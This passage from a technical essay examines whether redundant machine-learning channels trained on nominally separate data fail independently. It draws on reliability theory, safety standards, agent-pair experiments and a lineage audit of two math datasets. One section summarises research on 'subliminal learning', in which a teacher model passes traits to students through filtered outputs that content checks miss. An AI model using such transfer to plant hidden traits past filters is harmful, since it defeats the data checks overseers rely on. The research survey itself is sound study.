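| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not rates of joint failure. The last column also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers usually include a wrong option that looks right, and some answer keys contain mistakes. Either could lead unrelated models to give the same answer and be marked wrong.

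The researchers also estimated how much several factors increased agreement between two models. On Hugging Face, sharing a maker raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a maker raised it by only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. More accurate models agreed more even when they had different makers and architectures. The models are old now, but the trend gives no reason to expect that better models will have more varied errors.

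Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 look like a case of hidden reuse. On the roughly 22% of Helm questions that both got wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Two Llama models from Meta, one built on the other, agreed 97% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. Agreement this close is hard to explain unless the systems share a model or most of their training, so an engineer who saw it in two channels should ask both suppliers which models they started from.

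Shared errors also weaken one model's ability to check another. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently.

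The study compares existing models, and most makers do not disclose their full training data. It can therefore show that using models from different makers gives weak protection against shared errors, but not how many of those errors came from shared data.

### Agents from one maker and from several

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) reports an experiment that varied which models worked together. The researchers gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents, in which the first agent handed its work to the second. An agent failed if it broke a fixed rule, and a program rather than another model checked the rules. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

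| Pair | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Independence predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
| Two models from one vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
| Models from two vendors | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently. Using different models greatly reduced the association between failures, but it was still strong for agents from different vendors. Among agents with different models, having different vendors as well made no consistent difference.

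Some of the joint failures probably came from the handoff, because a second agent that receives bad work is likely to fail too. In a later test, the xAI model Grok 4.5 did the first part and failed only 1.7% of the time. The second agent, the same Mistral model as in the matched pairs, then failed only 5.9% of the time. This suggests that bad work from the first agent caused many of the Mistral model's failures in the main experiment.

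Redundant channels work in parallel, so the more relevant results come from arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work. The association persisted in these arrangements. In one, the odds ratio was about 18.5 for agents from different vendors and about 155 for two copies of one model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the models in this experiment but did not measure how much training data any two models shared. Different models usually differ in size and training, and somewhat in data. The result is a good reason not to use two copies of one model as redundant channels, but it can't show whether two different models would fail together less often if their training data had no common ancestor.

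### Traits that pass through generated data

A teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model trained on its answers, even when the answers don't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their standard experiment, they tell a teacher to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining answers often names the owl as its favourite animal.

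In the original experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two models have the same initial weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights toward the other's, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. A setting called the rank controls the size of the addition. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the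 same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

By November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the link to LoRA depended mostly on training settings. With the best learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time, but it too picked up the preference when it had far more data. A small test with full fine-tuning therefore cannot rule out the effect.

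The shared base model helped but was not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small language models whose makers had varied the initial weights, the order of the training data or the training corpus. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table's second column shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the third shows the median increase among those students.

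| Base models of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
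| OLMo: different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

The teacher's preference transferred far more strongly when the teacher and student came from the same model. Among different OLMo models, a shared corpus made little difference. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its finished text, sharing a base model no longer gave a consistent advantage, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

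Tang and colleagues also found that some of the published Pythia models in their own materials had the same initial weights, although they were supposed to have different ones. The team had to retrain two models to make the comparison. Other researchers who had relied on the labels would have believed that those models started from different weights.

Skills can also pass through generated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student from the same Qwen base model was trained on the answers. In the most successful setup, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron model stayed at about 9.5%, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

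Models with different names can still be similar enough for this kind of inheritance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tests two versions of OLMo 3, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning. The internal direction that represents a trait in one version helped predict number lists that the other version produced under the influence of that trait. The prediction was weaker than within a single version, and it did not work across model families.

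A teacher model can pass on traits in more ways through text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a preference passed between model families through ordinary answers, even after a filter had removed every obvious reference to it. Later readers could often identify the preference from subtle traces in the text, so the transfer may not have been strictly subliminal.

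A separation claim is most at risk when two channels are built on the same base model and trained on answers from a teacher that was also built on that model. Both could pick up the teacher's habits even if their training sets share no questions or answers, and a content search would find nothing. But these experiments mostly measured harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. None trained two students on separate data from one teacher and counted how often the students failed together.

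### Shared data or hard inputs

The two main explanations for joint failure are that models learned the same gaps and errors from shared data, and that some inputs are hard for any model, so even models with nothing in common will fail on them. The second explanation has a long history in software engineering, where Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

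Much of the evidence fits the second reading. Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset still had correlations of about 0.6. More accurate language models agreed more on their errors, regardless of who developed the models, as one would expect if the questions that better models still get wrong are mostly hard or mislabelled. But nearly all the networks in *Trivial or impossible* and similar studies were trained on ImageNet, so an image they all misclassify may be hard in itself or hard only for models trained on ImageNet.

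Hard inputs can't explain all joint failures, though. Bommasani and colleagues tested models on the same people whether or not the models shared training data, so the inputs were equally hard in both cases. The models with shared data still tended to have more joint failures. The comparison of ImageNet with its repainted version also kept the test images fixed. In both experiments, changing the training data changed how much the errors overlapped.

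To test whether shared data makes models fail together, an experiment has to vary only what the training sets share and keep the test inputs, model design, amount of data and individual accuracy the same. Any change in joint failure would then be due to the sharing. Models trained on separate records may still fail together because some inputs are hard, or because the records came from a common source or were labelled by the same rules. Splitting one dataset in half doesn't remove the last two causes. Ruling them out would take training sets that different people had collected from different places and labelled by different rules, and such sets usually differ in quality as well. Comparing finished products from different makers can't isolate the effect of sharing, because too many other things differ between them.

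None of the experiments described here varied lineage overlap alone. The closest ones varied record overlap, but compared only complete overlap with none. Others varied dataset overlap by degrees and found that models' internal representations became more alike as overlap increased, but that similarity is not a measure of joint failure. Testing lineage overlap alone would require building pairs of derived datasets with the same size and quality but different amounts of material from a common ancestor, then training a channel on each and counting the joint failures. Researchers could also plant known labelling errors in the ancestor to show directly whether two channels had inherited the same mistake.

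## What reliability theory asks of a claim of separate training data

Engineers offer the claim that two channels were trained on separate data as a reason to expect that the channels will seldom fail on the same input. Reliability theory, the mathematics of how often systems fail, shows how much they would have to prove to justify that expectation.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Let A equal 1 on every input where channel A fails and 0 on every other input, and define B in the same way for channel B. Both channels fail exactly when A × B equals 1, so the rate of joint failure is the average of A × B. By the definition of covariance, that average is

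P(both fail) = pA × pB + cov(A, B)

Here pA and pB are the channels' own failure rates. If both rates equal p and the failures have correlation ρ, the covariance is ρ × p(1 − p), which gives the formula used for the experiments above.

Suppose each channel fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, the covariance is zero and both channels fail on 1 input in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1, which is weak by most standards, adds 0.1 × 0.0099 to that rate and raises it to about 11 in 10,000.

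If two channels each fail on one in a hundred inputs, the correlation between their failures has to stay below about 0.01 to keep joint failures below twice the rate expected under independence. If each fails on one in a thousand, the limit is about 0.001. The limit falls as the channels become more reliable, and image classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset had correlations of around 0.6.

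### One inherited error

Now suppose that two pedestrian detectors learned from datasets with a common ancestor, in which someone had labelled people on scooters as vehicles. The inherited error makes both detectors fail on the same 0.5% of inputs. On the other 99.5%, each fails independently just often enough to bring its total to 1%, which works out at about 0.503% of those inputs. Then

P(both fail) = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00503² ≈ 0.00503

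This is about 50 times the figure for independent detectors. Nearly all the joint failures come from the inherited error, and the second detector catches only half of the first one's failures.

Engineers often describe such cases with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that come from causes it has in common with the other channel. For small failure rates,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

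In the scooter example, β is 0.5. Even if only one failure in twenty came from a shared cause, joint failures would be about six times as common as if failures were independent.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score a design on factors such as how far apart the channels are and how different their technology is, and the score gives a β usually between 0.5% and 10%. The checklist covers hardware failures, but an inherited labelling error is a design fault present from the start, so a β of 2% from the checklist would not indicate how often two neural networks fail together because of their data.

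### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs.

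Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 130 such inputs would be expected.

A second program still helped a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues plot data from Knight and Leveson's work and from a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, pairing two programs made failure 10 to 100 times less likely, which is equivalent to a β of roughly 1% to 10%. If failures were independent, pairing two programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would make failure 1,000 times less likely.

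None of these programs learned from data, so shared training data cannot explain their joint failures. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute those failures to the difficulty of the problem.

### Difficulty and method

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this explanation into mathematical form in 1985. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two teams that never communicate produce two random draws from this collection, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

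P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in this model separately built programs almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and never less often.

For example, suppose 2% of inputs are hard. On each hard input 45% of programs fail, and on each of the others only 0.1% fail. The average program then fails on about 1% of inputs, but two programs fail together on about 0.4%, which is 40 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. This is close to the scooter example, although nothing was inherited. A count of joint failures alone therefore cannot show whether shared data caused them.

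Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input may be hard for one method and easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. Suppose method A is more likely to fail on 2% of inputs, such as night scenes, and method B on a different 2%, such as fog. If the failure rates are otherwise the same as before, both channels fail together on only about 1 input in 50,000, a fifth of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

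Engineers can't assume that different methods have different weaknesses, though. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart that used LIDAR partly to cover the camera's blind spot. In the test room, the LIDAR sometimes missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance incorrectly.

The same reasoning extends to learned channels if the model includes the dataset. Let θ(x, D) be the probability that a model trained on dataset D fails on input x, and let θ(x) now be its average over all the datasets that the same collection process might have produced. If two channels of the same design are trained on one dataset,

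P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ(x)) + average over x of Var(θ(x, D))

The last variance is taken over datasets and measures how much chance differences between datasets matter. Training the channels on two datasets drawn separately from the same process removes that term and leaves the other two. A slip by one labeller belongs to the last term, so separate data protects against it. But if every labeller was instructed to treat scooter riders as vehicles, the error would be in both datasets and remain in the middle term.

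Separate data therefore does not guarantee independent failures. It is also not strictly necessary for useful diversity, because two channels trained on the same records can still have different weaknesses if their sensors or training methods differ enough.

### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets developers split a demanding safety requirement between two components that each meet a lower level, provided they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. To show this, they carry out a dependent failure analysis, in which they look for single causes that could disable both components and for ways one component's failure could bring down the other. The 2018 edition suggests types of connection to look for, such as shared resources and shared inputs. It has no requirement about shared training data, although an engineer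 could reasonably list a common dataset as another shared cause.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains why two older standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, fit learned components poorly. They deal with faults in the hardware and software that run a model, but a model can give a wrong answer without any such fault if its training data was inadequate. Burton considers ISO 21448 better suited to that problem. That standard covers hazards from the limitations of a vehicle system that is working as designed, and it requires developers to set a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with testable targets.

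Burton traces a failure from limits in the training data, to a weakness in the model, to an unsafe action that later checks fail to stop. Redundant calculation is one of those checks. A shared ancestor dataset could both cause the first channel's error and make the second channel less likely to detect it.

Two newer documents deal with AI directly. According to ISO's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. The summary of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Neither summary mentions training data shared between redundant channels, but both are short, so this is only weak evidence that the full texts omit the subject. TR 5469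 is a technical report and sets no requirements, though ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include them.

### A claim about two mathematics models

Suppose an engineer uses two language models to check each other's calculations and accepts an answer when they agree. One model, channel A, is fine-tuned on OpenThoughts-114k, and the other, channel B, on OpenR1-Math-220k. The datasets have different names and makers, and the engineer wants to write that the channels learned from separate data.

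Channel B's ancestry is easy to establish. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the team took 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, "an improved version of the NuminaMath-CoT dataset", had DeepSeek-R1 solve each at least twice, and kept the roughly 220,000 problems with at least one correct solution.

Channel A's ancestry takes more steps to trace. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenThoughts* that they started from a smaller dataset, Bespoke-Stratos-17k, and sampled more questions from the sources behind Sky-T1, an earlier reasoning model. They name three sources of programming questions "and more", but no source of mathematics questions. The card for the smaller dataset, *stratos r1* (Bespoke Labs, 2025), lists 10,000 mathematics problems from the AIME, MATH and Olympiads parts of NuminaMath. The Berkeley team's announcement, *Sky-T1*, lists the same three parts.

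The two channels probably used different editions of NuminaMath. When Hugging Face announced OpenR1-Math-220k on 10 February 2025, it described NuminaMath 1.5 as brand new and listed OpenThoughts-114k among the datasets already available. So OpenThoughts-114k must have used an older edition, most likely NuminaMath-CoT, from which version 1.5 was made.

| What the datasets could share | Finding | Basis |
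|---|---|---|
| Records | Probably many problems, but with no published count | Both sample the NuminaMath family |
| Source | Shared | NuminaMath |
| Labels | Probably shared in part | Answer keys from NuminaMath, with different checking programs |
| Teacher model | Shared | DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in both |

The filtering makes shared problems more likely. Both teams kept mathematics problems when DeepSeek-R1's answer matched the reference answer, so a problem that passed one team's filter would usually pass the other's.

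Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, come closest to measuring the overlap. They report merging about 569,000 mathematics questions from OpenR1, OpenThoughts, Light-R1 and SYNTHETIC-1 into a set of 412,000. Some of the difference comes from removing test questions and near-copies. Light-R1 also took questions from both OpenR1 and OpenThoughts, so it could account for much of the repetition. There seems to be a lot of overlap among the four sources, but these totals don't show how much is between the two that matter here.

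Even the size of channel A's mathematics data is unclear. Guha and colleagues report 89,000 mathematics questions in OpenThoughts-114k, while the MiroMind team counted about 56,000. The MiroMind team may have dropped some questions or used a narrower definition of mathematics.

Both datasets are public, so an engineer could compare the questions directly, but a careless comparison might find nothing. The mathematics prompts shown on the Bespoke-Stratos-17k card begin with an instruction to put the final answer in a box. If OpenThoughts-114k kept this format, hashing whole prompts would miss problems that are otherwise identical. The engineer should remove such instructions before comparing, then run a second search for lightly edited copies.

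The labels are harder to classify. Hugging Face used the program Math-Verify to compare DeepSeek-R1's answers with NuminaMath's, then used a Llama model to recover 28,000 problems that the program had rejected. Guha and colleagues used a language model to judge the mathematics. If a NuminaMath answer is wrong, both checks use the same wrong reference, so either both datasets lose the problem or both keep a solution that reaches the wrong answer. NuminaMath 1.5 may have corrected some of these errors.

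The clearest problem for this pair is their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and it extends beyond mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote channel A's answers to about 25,000 questions on programming, science or puzzles, subjects that OpenR1-Math-220k does not cover.

The claim also leaves out the models the engineer started from. Hugging Face fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct on its dataset, and Guha and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a later model in their series. An engineer who copied these choices would build both channels on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

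The strongest claim that the records support is something like this:

> We fine-tuned the two channels on two published datasets from different makers. Both datasets take mathematics problems from the NuminaMath family, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in both. We have not counted the problems the datasets share, and we do not claim that the channels fail independently.

Even this claim could go out of date with a routine upgrade. The next release in channel A's series, OpenThoughts2-1M, includes about 600,000 samples from OpenR1-Math, so an engineer who upgraded channel A to it would be training channel A on channel B's data.

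### The case for demanding disjoint lineage

An engineer could respond by requiring training sets with no common ancestor. The best argument for this is that it can remove causes of failure that nobody has thought to test for. If the two detectors' training sets share no ancestor, a mislabelled scooter in one set's ancestry can't affect the other detector, whether or not the test drives include scooters. The engineer can also impose the requirement before either detector exists, when changing suppliers is still cheap.

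A traced lineage is also the kind of evidence Burton thinks developers need when they argue for safety. Burton expects that tests of a system's outputs will typically not be enough to show that it meets its acceptance criterion, so developers also need evidence about the causes of errors and the measures against them.

But the requirement may be nearly impossible to verify, because tracing systems miss links and content searches miss rewritten material. An engineer who finds no common ancestor also cannot convert that result into a correlation or a β, and hard inputs will still cause joint failures whatever the search finds.

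Good data also comes from only a few sources. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that many mathematics datasets for training reasoning models took problems from NuminaMath. Guha and colleagues give one reason. They trained models on questions from 21 mathematics sources and compared the models' average scores on mathematics tests. Models trained on questions from OpenMathInstruct-2 scored 58.8 and those trained on NuminaMath 58.5, while the third-best source produced a score of 55.1 and the worst 38.6. They found that using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. Teams that act on this finding will tend to choose the same sources without consulting each other.

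Giving each channel one of the two best sources would barely reduce accuracy, but the channels would not have disjoint lineage, because both NuminaMath and OpenMathInstruct-2 go back to the MATH dataset. Strictly requiring disjoint lineage would push one channel to the third-best source or lower, if that source had a separate history. That channel would then fail more often, which could cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

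A narrower requirement can be much easier to meet. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the tests itself. Using it to write the solutions for one channel would remove the common teacher without any obvious loss of quality. I expect this would help the pair more than replacing a few thousand shared problems, but no experiment has compared the two changes.

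### The case for measuring joint failures

Alternatively, the engineer can count the channels' joint failures directly, as in the experiments above. This measures what the engineer cares about, whatever the cause, and requires only working models from the suppliers.

Showing that joint failures are rare takes many tests. If the true rate of joint failure is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, so an engineer needs about 3/q tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below q. If one joint failure occurs, the required number of tests rises to about 4.7/q.

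| Rate to rule out | Tests needed with no joint failure | Tests needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million |

A system must be considerably better than the target to pass reliably. If the true rate of joint failures is 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 tests is only about 22%.

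The independence assumption is tempting because it saves so much testing. To show that two channels each fail less than once in a thousand inputs, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests of each without a failure. If the channels fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, which would take 3 million tests to confirm directly. The claim of separate training data replaces almost all of those tests, and a dataset card is weak evidence for a claim used in this way.

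The numbers are larger still for whole vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

Strong dependence is much easier to detect. Suppose each channel fails on 1% of inputs. In 10,000 tests, channel A will fail about 100 times. Channel B should fail on about one of those inputs if the failures are independent, but on about 50 in the scooter example. Ruling out weak dependence takes more tests. Even if the channels really were independent, an engineer would need about 100,000 tests to have a four-in-five chance of showing that joint failures are no more than twice as common as independence predicts.

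So a moderate test programme can refute a claim of independence, or support an estimate such as 1 in 1,000 for the probability of both systems failing together, but it cannot support an estimate as low as 1 in a million.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Burton points out that a measured failure rate depends on how often dangerous situations occur among the test inputs, and that nobody can fully describe the distribution of those situations for a self-driving car. Deliberately choosing difficult inputs will reveal more joint failures per test, but the measured rate no longer estimates the rate on the road.

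Simulation makes it practical to run millions of tests, but it can leave out the cases that matter. The golf cart's blind-spot problem appeared in the test room but not in the fully virtual simulation, which modelled the sensors as better than they were.

A measured rate also applies only to the versions the engineer tested. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it misjudged 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously got right. If a second channel already failed on some of those sessions, retraining would have created new joint failures.

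Finally, engineers who measure joint failures still need to know about lineage, because test data has ancestors too. If the test labels contain the scooter error, two detectors that inherited it will both be marked correct, and the count will miss the most important shared failure. The mathematics pair has a related problem. Zhang, Deng and colleagues report that some questions in MATH-500, a popular test, had leaked into both OpenThoughts and Open-R1. An engineer who used MATH-500 to count joint failures could find very few simply because both channels had already seen some of the questions.
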